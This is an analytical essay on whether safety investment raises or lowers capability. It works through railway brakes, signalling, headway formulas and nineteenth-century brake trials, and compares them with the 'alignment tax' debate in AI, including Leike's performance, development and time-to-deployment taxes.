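# Does safety investment raise or lower what a technology can do? Evidence from railways, other technologies and frontier AI

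## The two claims, and the railway equipment behind the comparison

Safety investment is the money, time and design effort that the makers and operators of a technology spend on preventing harm. People have long asked whether it raises or lowers a technology's capability, meaning what the technology can do. Examples of capability are how fast trains can run, how much traffic a railway can carry, and which tasks an AI model can complete. The same question comes up for cars, nuclear power and medicines. AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one. An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what its developers and users intend. People who doubt that safety has to slow a technology down often argue that good brakes let trains run fast.

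We can call that answer the enabling claim. Its strongest form is that some performance is impossible without safety equipment. If a crew can't stop a long train on a downhill stretch, for example, the railroad can run only short or slow trains there. According to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*, better brakes, linked from car to car, made longer trains and bigger loads possible, because a heavier train needs more stopping power. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* likewise credits the new freight brakes and couplers with higher productivity as well as better safety.

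The strong form of the opposing claim, the cost claim, is close to pure logic. The best safe design can't outperform the best design overall, because the safe designs are among all the designs a builder could choose. A builder who doesn't care about harm can copy the careful builder's work wherever it helps performance and skip it everywhere else. So safety can at best leave performance unchanged, even before anyone pays for testing. American railroads made a plainer version of this argument in the 1880s. McDonald (1993) recounts in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* that they generally opposed safety legislation because of the expense and because they expected it to make operations less efficient. They bought equipment accordingly. Ezra Miller's 1863 coupling, which removed the slack between cars and cushioned them in a sudden stop, was adopted on passenger trains, but its price kept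 it off freight trains.

Each claim depends on a doubtful assumption. The enabling claim is true only if operators hold back when they lack the equipment, but McDonald describes American railroads running ever heavier and faster trains over bridges that gave way under them. The cost claim is true only if the careless builder knows in advance which safety work will be worth the effort, which is hard to know when building something new.

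### How trains stopped, kept their distance and joined up

In the 1860s the driver of an American train had very little braking power. He could reverse the engine or brake the wheels of the locomotive and its tender. Brakemen slowed the rest of the train by turning a handwheel on each car, which on a freight train meant working from the roofs while the cars were moving. A car didn't begin to brake until a brakeman reached it, and each brakeman could reach only a few cars.

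George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869. The later, automatic kind applies the brakes when air pressure drops. A pump on the locomotive sends compressed air through a pipe running the length of the train, filling a small tank under each car. Full pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off. When the driver lets air out, the drop in pressure makes every tank push air into its own car's brake cylinder, so one person can brake the whole train from the front. If the train breaks in two, the hose separates, the air escapes and both halves stop. This mattered because loose cars running away downhill were a well-known cause of wrecks at the time.

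Early railways kept trains apart by time. Station staff held each train for a set number of minutes after the previous one had left, without knowing whether the earlier train was still moving. If it had broken down round a curve, one of its crew had to run back along the line with a flag or a lamp, hoping to get far enough to warn the next train. The block system keeps trains apart by distance instead. The railway divides its line into sections, and a signalman admits a train to a section only after the next signalman along has telegraphed that the train ahead has left it. Later, the track circuit made this automatic. A weak current runs through the rails, and the wheels of any train in the section short it out, which sets the signal behind the train to "stop". The American Railway Association's *Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922) called the track circuit the fundamental unit behind automatic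 block signals and interlocking.

At a junction, a signalman could set the points (the movable rails that steer a train on to one track or another) for the branch line and then mistakenly clear the signal for a train on the main line. Interlocking prevents this by connecting the levers so that the signal lever stays locked until the points are right, and pulling it then locks the points in place. Train control guards against the driver's mistakes by braking the train automatically when he passes a stop signal or exceeds a permitted speed. It depends on the air brake because it needs brakes on the cars that it can apply. Train control came last. Charles Francis Adams's *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879) already had a chapter on each of the others: the automatic block system, interlocking and the Westinghouse brake.

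American railways usually joined cars with a link and pin, an iron loop that fitted into a socket on each car and was held by a pin dropped through it. It was cheap, but a man had to stand between two cars as they came together and guide the loop into the socket, and experienced men often had fingers missing. The loose fit also left slack, so each car started with a jerk. Eli Janney's coupler, patented in 1873, works like two half-closed hands hooking into each other. It closes on contact, so nobody has to stand between the cars, and it leaves much less slack. The Master Car Builders Association, which set standards for American rolling stock, obtained a partial waiver of the patent rights in 1888, and couplers of Janney's type became the national standard.

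### One brake, two true claims

If a railroad fits air brakes to a train and changes nothing else, the train has the same cars, load and timetable as before, plus pipes, hoses, tanks and a pump that the railroad has to buy and maintain. The brake then only adds cost, leaving aside the wrecks it prevents and the brakemen's wages it might save. If the railroad also rewrites the timetable to suit the brake, the train may run faster or be longer than any manager would have allowed with brakemen working from the roofs, and the same brake has added capability. The two comparisons differ only in whether the operation is held fixed. Much of the argument about safety and capability goes wrong on this point, and people also misunderstand each other on four further questions.

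The effect of a safety device can differ from the effect of a law requiring it (a mandate). According to Linda Hall Library, the Westinghouse automatic brake was on 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars in the United States by 1880, when Congress had not yet required any. Any effect those brakes had on speed or traffic was therefore not caused by the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which eventually made power brakes and automatic couplers compulsory. A mandate's effect includes only what happens because of it, so it can be smaller than the device's effect. It could conceivably be larger, because freight cars travelled in different companies' trains, and a railroad got less from its own brakes when other companies' cars had none.

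A device can also raise the limit on performance when nobody is operating near that limit. Suppose new signals raise line capacity, the most trains per hour that the track can carry, from twelve to twenty, while traffic stays at eight trains an hour. An engineer who measures capacity will report a gain of two thirds, an economist who measures tonnage will find none, and both will be correct.

In 1893, one in nine American trainmen was injured and one in 115 died, according to figures McDonald takes from the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. The companies that chose the couplers did not have to compensate workers for much of this harm because, as Aldrich explains in *Safety First*, the law of the period greatly limited employers' responsibility for accidents. An automatic coupler could therefore lose money for a railroad and still leave the country better off.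 "Safety costs too much" and "safety pays" may both be true, depending on whether one counts only the company's costs and gains or everyone's.

Some burdens are also temporary. While a railroad is changing its couplers, yard crews have to handle cars with both kinds. Once every car is converted, only upkeep remains. American railroads didn't fully comply with the 1893 Act until August 1900, so anyone who measured its burden in 1897 would have done so at the most awkward stage of the changeover and could easily have thought the burden was permanent.

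### Alignment training

In AI, the closest equivalent to fitting brakes is a further round of training. A large language model begins as a pretrained model, which developers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency but doesn't make it helpful. Alignment training comes next. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) sets out the usual order, in which developers first fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good responses, then adjust it towards the answers people prefer. The classic method for the second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score highly on the reward model. Usually, training also penalises drift from the starting model by maximising r − β·KL, where r is the reward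 model's score, KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how much that movement counts. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes a more direct method, direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to the human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of these methods through to Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written set of principles. Developers use the same kinds of training to make a model refuse harmful requests. The drift penalty helps explain why people worried about an alignment tax, since training that changes how a model behaves can also damage what it already did well.

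### Where the "alignment tax" came from

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano attributed the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* agrees that Yudkowsky had the idea and Christiano made the term popular. The two men seem to have had somewhat different costs in mind. *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, lists a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky whose title is about added development time. Christiano's talk was about competence. He imagined a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is intelligent and capable, and the tax was the gap between them, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

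Christiano also distinguished paying the tax from reducing it. Paying it means persuading individual developers to accept it, or arranging for a group of them to accept it together so that nobody loses out by going first. Researchers can reduce it by improving the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align until they compete with the rest, or by finding ways to align the algorithms that developers already use. On the railways, the 1893 Act made the companies pay the tax together, and Westinghouse reduced it in about 1887 by reworking his passenger brake so that it would work on long freight trains.

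By 2021 the term had reached technical papers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) described the general worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. To check whether prompts have this effect, they proposed running the same evaluation with and without them. They headed the passage "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", so whether alignment lowers or raises performance was an open question from early on.

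*Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, sensibly notes that the word "tax" can mislead, since it covers developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. Its scale runs from "No Tax", where aligning a system loses no performance and there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one, to "Max Tax", where aligning it loses all performance. The scale does not go below zero, a limit that *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) highlights. The two positions differ more in wording than in substance, because they assume different baselines. If the comparison is with the best unaligned system that anyone could have built, the logic of the cost claim applies and the tax cannot fall below zero, but it can be negative if the comparison is with the same model before its alignment training.

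### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike gives the most useful breakdown in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay circulating by January 2023, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. He calls any additional cost of aligning an AI system an alignment tax and sorts these costs into three kinds.

A performance tax is a loss of ability. If the pretrained model scores Z on some capability and the aligned model scores Z′, which is lower, the developer has paid a performance tax on that capability. Leike's example is the first version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by giving GPT-3 alignment training. It lost ground on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and mixing pretraining data back into the training recovered most of the loss, though not all. Benchmark points are hard to put a price on, so Leike suggests another unit: how much extra computing the aligned model needs,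 when it is answering, to get back from Z′ to Z. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four on a tenth of its tasks, he makes the tax 40%. (That is right if the four attempts come on top of a first one that failed. If the first attempt is one of the four, the extra is 30%.)

Development taxes are the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, software, computing and payments to the people who compare answers. Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that spending doesn't depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort and a smaller share of the budget. In practice, though, Leike expects companies to put larger teams on their larger models.

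The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. Leike credits Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, with this framing. The team has to collect prompts and demonstrations, fine-tune the model, collect comparisons, train the reward model, run the reinforcement learning and have people evaluate the result. These steps happen in sequence, and each tends to need a few tries. The process took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time of the essay, the team could produce a pretty good model within three months because it could reuse data and code. But Leike warns that models will at some point do work that people struggle to evaluate. The existing methods will then no longer be enough, and experience with them won't make developing an aligned model faster.

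AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a very similar division, into performance, cost and date, and shows how one method can do well on some and badly on another. It rates training advanced AI systems to have human values as very competitive on performance and pretty competitive on cost, but not on date, because the method is probably harder to get right and so would take longer to get working.

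All three of Leike's taxes fall on the developer. They leave out harm to other people, just as the railroads' accounts left out brakemen's lost fingers. Leike cares about the size of the taxes for commercial reasons. If two companies have equally good pretrained models but only one incurs a performance tax, customers who need the lost capability will go to the other. He thinks even a 10% tax might be too much where customers can switch easily, unless somebody enforces alignment standards on every company. He points to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion or Midjourney and was used less, though he adds that the products differed in other ways and that this is only a correlation.

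A developer may be able to bear a much higher tax when it has no market to lose. Leike's example is an AI system that does alignment research. Suppose the computing for this research, before any tax, would cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system. A 1,000% tax adds ten times that amount, raising the cost to 11%, which is a lot of money but which a developer might well pay. This only works if the next system's own performance tax isn't much higher than the current one's. Otherwise, Leike warns, the taxes compound from one generation to the next.

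## Calculating how brakes and signals limit speed and traffic

The claim that good brakes let trains run fast is partly about mechanics, and we can check that part with arithmetic. One formula gives the highest speed at which a train can still stop in the distance available. Another gives the headway, the time between one train and the next on the same track, which determines how many trains can run per hour.

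### The fastest train that can stop in time

A train travelling at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a steady rate b, takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v/2 × v/b, or v²/2b. A train that is doing 35 mph and loses 1 mph every second travels 898 feet before stopping, which takes 35 seconds. At 70 mph it needs four times that distance, because the speed is squared.

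Suppose the train must stop within a fixed distance D, perhaps because the driver can't see any further ahead. Setting the stopping distance v²/2b equal to D gives v = √(2bD). If the brakes become twice as strong, the permitted speed rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Doubling the speed would take brakes four times as strong.

The rate b is the total braking force divided by the train's mass, so it depends on how many cars have working brakes. If only the locomotive and tender brake, doubling the train's weight halves b, and the permitted speed falls by 29%. If every car has its own brake, each added car increases both braking force and mass, so b stays roughly the same. The mechanics therefore support the enabling claim best for long trains.

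Japan had a rule of this form, a transport ministry ordinance that required trains to stop within 600 metres. According to a railway text in the Nippon Foundation's library, in 1996 the rule held trains on the older, narrow-gauge lines to 130 km/h, although the cars could have reached about 200. To stop from 200 km/h in 600 metres, a train would have to brake at about 2.6 metres per second per second, 2.4 times as hard as it does from 130. That is twice the limit of 1.3 that North American transit engineers recommend for an ordinary stop. The Transportation Research Board's *Rail Transit Capacity* (1996) traces this limit to the 1930s, when an engineer named Hirschfeld put people on a moving platform, including some who were pregnant, drunk or holding packages, and measured when they lost their balance or became uncomfortable. Emergency brakes can act harder than this, but passengers' balance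 and comfort limit b for everyday stops, however good the brakes are.

The real gain from stronger brakes is also usually below 41%. Another planning calculation from the Nippon Foundation uses the same 600 metres, the distance at which planners assume a driver can see a signal. The train must slow to 45 km/h by the time it passes a caution signal. Doubling the braking rate from 1 km/h per second to 2 raises the permitted speed from 70 km/h to 88, a gain of 26%. One reason the gain is smaller is that the calculation allows eight seconds before the brakes take hold, which stronger brakes don't shorten. At 88 km/h the train covers nearly 200 of its 600 metres in that time. The other reason is that the train only has to slow down rather than stop, so part of its permitted speed doesn't depend on the brakes.

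Better brakes helped Britain's High Speed Train go faster. It ran at 125 mph on lines with signals spaced for 100 mph trains. According to Swindon Panel Reference's *Speeds*, a page on a signalling website, the key to the design was that the train could stop within the distances already allowed for older trains. By the formula, that required brakes about 56% stronger. The railway could then raise the speed without moving the signals, though it also needed engines that could reach 125 mph.

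### Forster's formula for trains per hour

On a busy city line, the number of trains can matter more than their speed. A. D. J. Forster discussed this in *The Capacity of Rapid Transit Railways*, a paper he read to the Sydney University Engineering Society in November 1918. He thought trains had become too fast and heavy to follow one another as city trams did, with each driver watching for the tail of the train ahead. He didn't think signals were enough either, because an electric train had only one man in the cab to watch for them. He therefore assumed that the line had automatic train stops. A train stop is an arm beside the track that rises when its signal shows "stop". If a train passes the raised arm, the arm opens a valve on the train's brake pipe, which applies the emergency brakes.

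A train stop only helps if the train then has room to stop before it hits anything. Forster followed the usual practice of placing signals one and a half braking distances apart, with the extra half as a margin for error. The two signals behind a train show "stop", the next shows "caution" and the one behind that shows "clear". To avoid slowing down, a following train must therefore stay three signal sections back, or four and a half braking distances.

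Trains get in each other's way most at stations, where one has to stop and leave before the next can come in. Forster's formula for the headway there is

I = V/2a + L/V + (nk + 1)V/2b + t

I is the headway in seconds, V the top speed, a the rate of acceleration, b the rate of braking, L the length of a train and t the length of the station stop. There are n signal sections between trains, and k is the length of each section divided by the braking distance, V²/2b. The number of trains an hour is 3,600/I.

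The terms are easier to follow if we first assume that neither train stops. The second train then has to cover n sections plus one train length to reach the first train's position. At full speed, the sections take nkV/2b seconds and the train length takes L/V. A train that stops also loses time compared with running at full speed. It loses V/2b seconds braking, t seconds standing at the platform, and V/2a seconds getting back up to speed.

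In Forster's main example, trains are 500 feet long, have a top speed of 35 mph (51.3 feet per second), stop at stations for 30 seconds, and accelerate and brake at 1 mph per second. With n = 3 and k = 1.5, nk + 1 is 5.5. The table gives each term in seconds.

| Case | V/2a | L/V | (nk + 1)V/2b | t | Headway | Trains an hour | Forster's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 17.5 | 9.7 | 96.3 | 30 | 153.5 | 23.5 | 23.4 |
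| Acceleration doubled | 8.8 | 9.7 | 96.3 | 30 | 144.7 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Braking doubled | 17.5 | 9.7 | 48.1 | 30 | 105.4 | 34.2 | 34.1 |
| Caution signals enforced (n = 2) | 17.5 | 9.7 | 70.0 | 30 | 127.2 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Caution enforced and braking doubled | 17.5 | 9.7 | 35.0 | 30 | 92.2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

His figures are right, apart from rounding. Doubling the acceleration gains 6%, and doubling the braking gains 46%. Braking matters much more because the train accelerates only once, while the safety rules require several braking distances of clear track behind it. *Rail Transit Capacity* also found that, for modern trains, braking affects headway more than acceleration does.

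In the fourth row, train control raises the line's capacity by a fifth with the same trains. Forster described a system that had run successfully the year before on a section of the New York subway. Each car carried a speed governor driven from an axle, and electrified ramps beside the track signalled whether the car could continue at full speed. If it couldn't, a cam in the car traced out a braking curve, and the brakes came on automatically whenever the car went faster than the curve allowed. A whistle warned the driver when he was close to the limit. Since a train could no longer reach a stop signal at full speed, the railway didn't need a spare section beyond the signal, and two sections between trains were enough. Forster reported that the system would have been installed on a considerable length of new subway if not for legal difficulties, which he attributed mainly to wartime prices.

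He then considered perfect speed control, which would keep trains exactly one braking distance apart at any speed. He gave 37.8 trains an hour for this in his main example, but his formula gives 39.5. His figures for perfect control with doubled acceleration (43.1) and doubled braking (48.9) are correct, so 37.8 looks like a slip. Using 39.5, doubling the braking gains 24% under perfect control, compared with 38% when the system enforces caution signals and 46% with train stops alone. Better brakes add less capacity once train control has reduced the number of braking distances between trains.

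Lengthening the trains raises capacity more than any of these changes. Doubling the length of the trains in the starting case to 1,000 feet would reduce the number of trains an hour from 23.5 to 22.1 but raise the number of cars an hour by 88%. This assumes that a long train brakes as hard as a short one, which brakes on every car make possible. Forster showed that, at a given speed and braking rate, longer trains always carry more people an hour. He noted that in practice the cost of longer stations limits train length.

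### Why faster trains can mean fewer trains

Engineers had a saying, which Forster quoted: "The lower the maximum speed, the greater the train capacity." He showed that it is true only down to a certain speed. On open track with no stations, a train has to cover four and a half braking distances plus its own length to reach the position of the train ahead, so

I = (4.5 × V²/2b + L)/V = 9V/4b + L/V

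The first term grows with speed because braking distance grows faster than speed. The second shrinks because a faster train takes less time to travel its own length. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at V = ⅔√(bL). For 500-foot trains that brake at 2 mph per second, this is 17.4 mph, and the trains can follow each other every 39 seconds, or 92 an hour. For the same trains, the limit is 79 an hour at 10 mph, 73 at 35 mph and 43 at 70 mph.

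At the best speed the headway is 3√(L/b), so doubling the braking rate raises the number of trains an hour by 41%. It also raises the best speed by 41%. A railway that already runs faster than its best speed gains more. At 35 mph, for example, doubling the braking rate from 1 to 2 mph per second raises capacity from 41 to 73 trains an hour.

Current practice uses the same method. The *Transit Capacity and Quality of Service Manual* (2013), a standard American reference, adds up the time to clear the platform, the time to cover a train length, a multiple of V/2b, the station stop, and allowances for reaction times and small delays. Forster's multiple was 5.5 with train stops and 4 with enforced caution signals. The manual's standard values give multiples of about 3.7 for ordinary three-colour signals, 2.5 for signals displayed in the driver's cab, and 2.3 for moving-block control, which tracks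 each train continuously and comes close to Forster's perfect system. For the manual's trains, which are 650 feet long and brake at about 3 mph per second, a formula like Forster's gives a best speed of about 27 mph with three-colour signals and 32 mph with cab signals. The manual's graphs show 28 and 32 mph.

Few railways would choose to run at the speed that maximizes traffic if they could go faster. *Rail Transit Capacity* calls a limit of about 31 mph on open track uneconomic. Slower trains take longer over each trip, so the line needs more cars to carry the same number of people, and some passengers stop using it. The manual notes that commuter railways may choose to run fewer trains an hour so that each can go faster. "Capability" here includes both speed and traffic, which a railway has to trade against each other, and someone who measures only one could misjudge the effect of a better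 brake.

### Better equipment and wider margins

In Forster's formula, a better brake raises b, which shortens the headway, while a stricter spacing rule raises n or k, which lengthens it. Much of the disagreement between the enabling claim and the cost claim arises because people call both changes "safety".

If a regulator required signals to stand two braking distances apart instead of one and a half, with the same trains and brakes as in the starting case, the braking term would rise from 96.3 seconds to 122.5. The railway might well be safer, but the line would carry 20.0 trains an hour instead of 23.5, a loss of 15%.

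Forster's train stops also came with a wider margin. If a railway could trust every driver to obey a stop signal, it could do without the spare section beyond the signal and run 28.3 trains an hour. Protecting passengers from a driver who misses the signal requires a third section, which lowers the figure to 23.5. Speed control gives the same protection at 28.3 trains an hour. The same safety requirement therefore reduced the line's capacity by about a sixth with train stops and not at all with speed control, leaving aside the price of the equipment.

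A better brake can also add little capacity if the signalling rules don't change with it. Suppose the railway in the starting case fits brakes that are twice as strong but leaves its signals where they are. Each section is now three times as long as the new braking distance, and capacity rises from 23.5 trains an hour to only 24.9. To reach 34.2, the railway has to move its signals closer together, which would give it the same safety margin as before, measured in braking distances. If it leaves them alone, most of the improvement goes into extra safety.

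Trains can run closer together when engineers have good reason to rely on their brakes. Under moving-block control, a train has to keep its calculated braking distance plus a safety distance from the train ahead. Vancouver's SkyTrain uses a safety distance of only 50 metres, which *Rail Transit Capacity* attributes to its short trains and to brakes that work even if the power fails. More conventional trains need three or four times as much. Setting the distance takes judgement about the worst case, and sometimes a compromise with the regulator. In the report's example with identical trains, a safety distance that varies with speed allows a train every 97 seconds, or 37 an hour. A fixed distance adds eight seconds, which reduces the number to 34 an hour.

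The *Transit Capacity and Quality of Service Manual* predicted the same problem with positive train control, which American law requires on many main lines. It said a well-designed system need not reduce capacity much where all the trains are similar, but capacity might fall on lines that mix freight and passenger trains, because the system has to allow for something close to the worst train in the worst conditions. The manual made this forecast in 2013, while the regulations were still changing.

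MLIT (2018), the technical standard of Japan's transport ministry, requires main signals to be visible from the distance an approaching train needs to slow down or stop as signalled. Better brakes shorten the distance needed under such a rule, but they allow higher speeds under a rule that fixes the distance in metres, like the old 600-metre limit.

### What else can limit a line

The formula v = √(2bD) limits a train's speed only if the railway insists that the train be able to stop in time. Otherwise, a train with weak brakes can go as fast as its engine can pull it. The failing bridges suggest that not every American company insisted on safety.

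Better brakes increase even a careful railway's traffic only if brakes or signals were limiting it. Forster deliberately left out the roadbed, gradients, curves, junctions and power supply, and assumed that the railway could handle whatever traffic came. The manual says that the "weakest link" sets the capacity of a line. It lists sharp curves near busy stations, junctions where one train has to wait for another, and terminals where trains take too long to turn round. On a freight line of the 1880s, the weakest link might have been a shortage of freight or a locomotive too weak to pull a longer train, but the formula can't be used to identify which it was.

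Real signals did not always stand where a braking calculation would have put them. In 1922 R. C. Johnson, signal engineer of the Brooklyn Rapid Transit company, explained in *Locating Automatic Block Signals for Heavy Traffic* that railways had placed many block signals at more or less regular intervals between existing interlocking signals, adjusting for stations, curves, tunnels, the driver's view and the signals on the other track. On such a line, trains could be kept much farther apart than their brakes required, and better brakes would not have reduced that distance until someone moved the signals.

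*Rail Transit Capacity* reports a survey of transit operators in which stations were the limit on capacity in 79% of cases. This limit combines the time a train spends at the platform with the time the next train takes to replace it, and only the second part depends on brakes and signals. The report also gives measurements for subway lines running at capacity at Grand Central in New York in February 1995. The average headway was 165 seconds: 64 with the train at the platform, 55 to keep a safe distance from the next train, and 46 of slack to absorb delays. If better brakes and signals had halved the 55 seconds, the line could have gone from about 22 trains an hour to 26. That is a useful gain, but less than half the percentage increase that Forster calculated for doubling the braking rate.

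Grand Central is also unusual. According to the manual, very few rail transit lines in the United States and Canada operate at capacity, so a higher limit would go unused on most of them.

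## Brake trials and the economic value of compulsory brakes and couplers

A railway can use a formula to calculate what a stronger brake would be worth only if somebody has measured how strong the brake is. Engineers made three important sets of measurements between 1875 and 1887. The first two were on British passenger trains, and the third was on American freight trains, where the air brake at first worked badly.

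### How hard a passenger train could brake

*The Battle of the Brakes*, a chapter of Adams's 1879 book, describes the trials that Britain's Royal Commission on railway accidents held at Newark in 1875. Two engineers, helped by soldiers from the Royal Engineers, tested eight rival brakes in about seventy runs over six days. Each brake had its own specially prepared train of a locomotive and thirteen cars. The team also ran trains with only hand brakes for comparison.

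The hand-braked trains took 1,120 yards to stop from an average of 47 mph. Westinghouse's automatic air brake beat the other seven, and its results persuaded the commission that a train should be able to stop from 50 mph in 275 yards on level track. That requires about 4.6 times the braking force of the hand-braked trains, after allowing for the difference in speed. A hand-braked train could have stopped within 275 yards only if it was going no faster than about 23 mph. Two years later, in trials on the North Eastern Railway, stops from 50 mph averaged about 217 yards.

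The Newark trials are good evidence for the mechanical part of the enabling claim, because the engineers compared similar trains with different brakes. But they measured stopping distances, and railway managers decided whether to run trains any faster. Many British managers did not fit continuous brakes, which work along the whole train from one control. At the end of 1878, only about a sixth of passenger locomotives and a fifth of carriages had them. Adams complained that each company chose whichever type its officers had a stake in. When a carriage passed on to a line with a different type, the crew had to go back to hand brakes. Parliament did not make continuous brakes compulsory on passenger trains until 1889.

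In 1878 and 1879 Captain Douglas Galton worked with Westinghouse to measure how brake blocks act on wheels. According to Selfe's *Railway Brakes*, a paper for an engineering association in New South Wales, Galton proved that a train slows fastest when the blocks grip the wheels just short of making them skid. Skidding also wears flat patches on the tyres.

A Professor Warren gave two more of Galton's results in the discussion of Selfe's paper. The friction needed to lock a wheel is the same at any speed. But a given force on the brake blocks produces less friction at higher speeds, and less still when the blocks have been rubbing for some time. A pressure that is safe at 50 mph may therefore lock the wheels as the train slows down, unless the driver reduces it.

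Warren also quoted Galton's rule that, on level track, the braking force as a percentage of the train's weight is 3.34v²/d, where v is the speed in miles per hour and d is the stopping distance in feet. This is the earlier stopping formula in different units. By this rule, the Newark standard required a braking force of about 10% of the train's weight, whereas the hand-braked trains managed about 2%. To find how hard the blocks must press, an engineer divides the braking percentage by the coefficient of friction. If the coefficient averaged 0.15 over the stop, the blocks would have to press with a force of about two thirds of the train's weight to meet the Newark standard.

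The braking rate b in the earlier formulas is therefore an average over the whole stop. If the pressure on the blocks stays the same, b is lower for a stop from 60 mph than for one from 30 mph, so a calculation that holds b constant will underestimate the stopping distance of fast trains.

### Why fifty freight cars were harder to stop

American freight trains of the 1880s commonly had thirty to fifty cars. When the driver opened his brake valve, the air in the brake pipe could escape only through that opening on the locomotive. The pressure fell at the front of the train long before it fell at the back, so the front cars braked first and the rear cars ran into them. In *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (1984), the historian Steven Usselman cites letters about these shocks from the Union Pacific, the Southern Pacific and the Santa Fe, which he found in the files of another railroad, the Chicago,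 Burlington and Quincy.

The Master Car Builders' Association tested freight brakes at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887. A committee chaired by Godfrey Rhodes of the Burlington railroad ran the tests, which covered more than stopping distance. In one, the crew parted a 25-car train between the thirteenth and fourteenth cars to see how the brakes would respond. According to a 1904 account reprinted by Menrva Books (2012), only the Westinghouse and Eames companies could attempt this. On one Eames run, the driver did not hold off the brakes on the front half because of a misunderstanding about orders, and the rear half ran into it and damaged two cars. Another test, which the competitors' drivers dreaded, required them to take fifty cars, half of them empty, down two miles of gradient at a steady 15 mph.

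Westinghouse applied for a patent on a remedy in November 1886, a few months after the first trials. *Fluid-Pressure Automatic-Brake Mechanism* describes a new valve that worked like the existing one in an ordinary stop. In an emergency, the driver suddenly reduced the pressure in the brake pipe by about 20 pounds per square inch, which pushed the valve's piston further than usual and uncovered another port, letting air flow from the pipe straight into the brake cylinder. Every car had such a valve, so a fifty-car train now had fifty openings through which air could leave the pipe, and they opened in quick succession. This air, which the driver had previously released at the locomotive, now provided about 25 pounds per square inch of pressure in the cylinders.

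This was still too slow. In the 1887 trials, the best stops came from Carpenter and Westinghouse brakes with valves worked by electricity, which reached every car at almost the same moment. Warren reported that the Carpenter brake stopped fifty cars, 33 of them loaded, from 20 mph in about 170 feet. People in the rear car felt less of a shock, and those at the front felt only an elastic surge. With air-operated valves, the train needed about three times the distance and the shock was still considerable. But Warren thought that electricity would be unreliable in the hands of ordinary drivers and that engineers could make the brakes act quickly by other means.

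Westinghouse managed it that autumn. He enlarged the pipe and altered the valve again, so that a sudden opening at the locomotive sent a pressure wave down the whole train, tripping the valves as it went. In November the Decatur Daily Republican's *Air-Brakes for Freight Trains* reported that a train of 25 new freight cars, on a run near Cleveland, stopped several times from 20 mph within half a dozen car lengths. That would be around 200 feet if the cars were about 35 feet long. However, this was a newspaper report, and the train was half as long as those at Burlington.

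The air brake of 1885 could not have made long freight trains practical, because adding cars made its main fault worse. A manager who rejected it after the first Burlington trials would have had good reasons, but they would have been out of date within about eighteen months.

### Why passenger trains got air brakes first

American railroads had fitted air brakes to nearly all their passenger trains by about 1877, sixteen years before Congress required them. In 1889, according to federal figures, 95% of passenger locomotives and 92% of passenger cars had automatic air brakes. But the economic historian Albert Fishlow (1966), in *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910*, reports that in 1890 little more than half of freight locomotives and fewer than a tenth of freight cars had air brakes. Only about 10% of cars had automatic couplers, although almost all passenger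 cars did.

Usselman gives several reasons for the difference. The public was demanding safer passenger travel before Westinghouse invented the air brake, but people seem to have worried about freight brakes only after it existed. The brake also worked well on short trains but badly on long ones. Finally, any freight car might be in another company's train, and by 1885 American railroads owned more than 800,000 of them.

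Air brakes need a continuous pipe, so the driver can control the brakes only on the cars ahead of the first one without a pipe. Suppose that one car in twelve has air brakes and that yards put trains together at random. The driver then controls the brakes on less than a tenth of a car on average. If half of all cars have air brakes, the average is one car, and if 90% have them, it is nine. A railroad could do better by sorting the braked cars to the front, but this took extra work in its yards. The first companies to fit the brakes therefore got little for their money, and most of the benefit came near the end of the changeover.

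Fishlow found this explanation less convincing. He argued that many railroads were large enough that exchanging cars was not an overriding concern, and that the properties of the brakes and couplers were well known. He thought the railroads delayed because the equipment wasn't worth much to them. As evidence he pointed to steel rails, which railroads bought voluntarily even though they cost considerably more than iron ones. Steel rails covered almost 30% of American track by 1880 and 80% by 1890.

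But a mile of steel rail benefits the railroad that lays it from the first day, whatever other companies do. The comparison therefore shows that steel rails were a better purchase for one railroad acting alone, not that they were worth more to all the railroads together. Usselman adds that managers in the 1880s argued over how much they would gain from faster freight trains and didn't fully understand the economic effects of the brake. He accepts that, in hindsight, Fishlow may be right.

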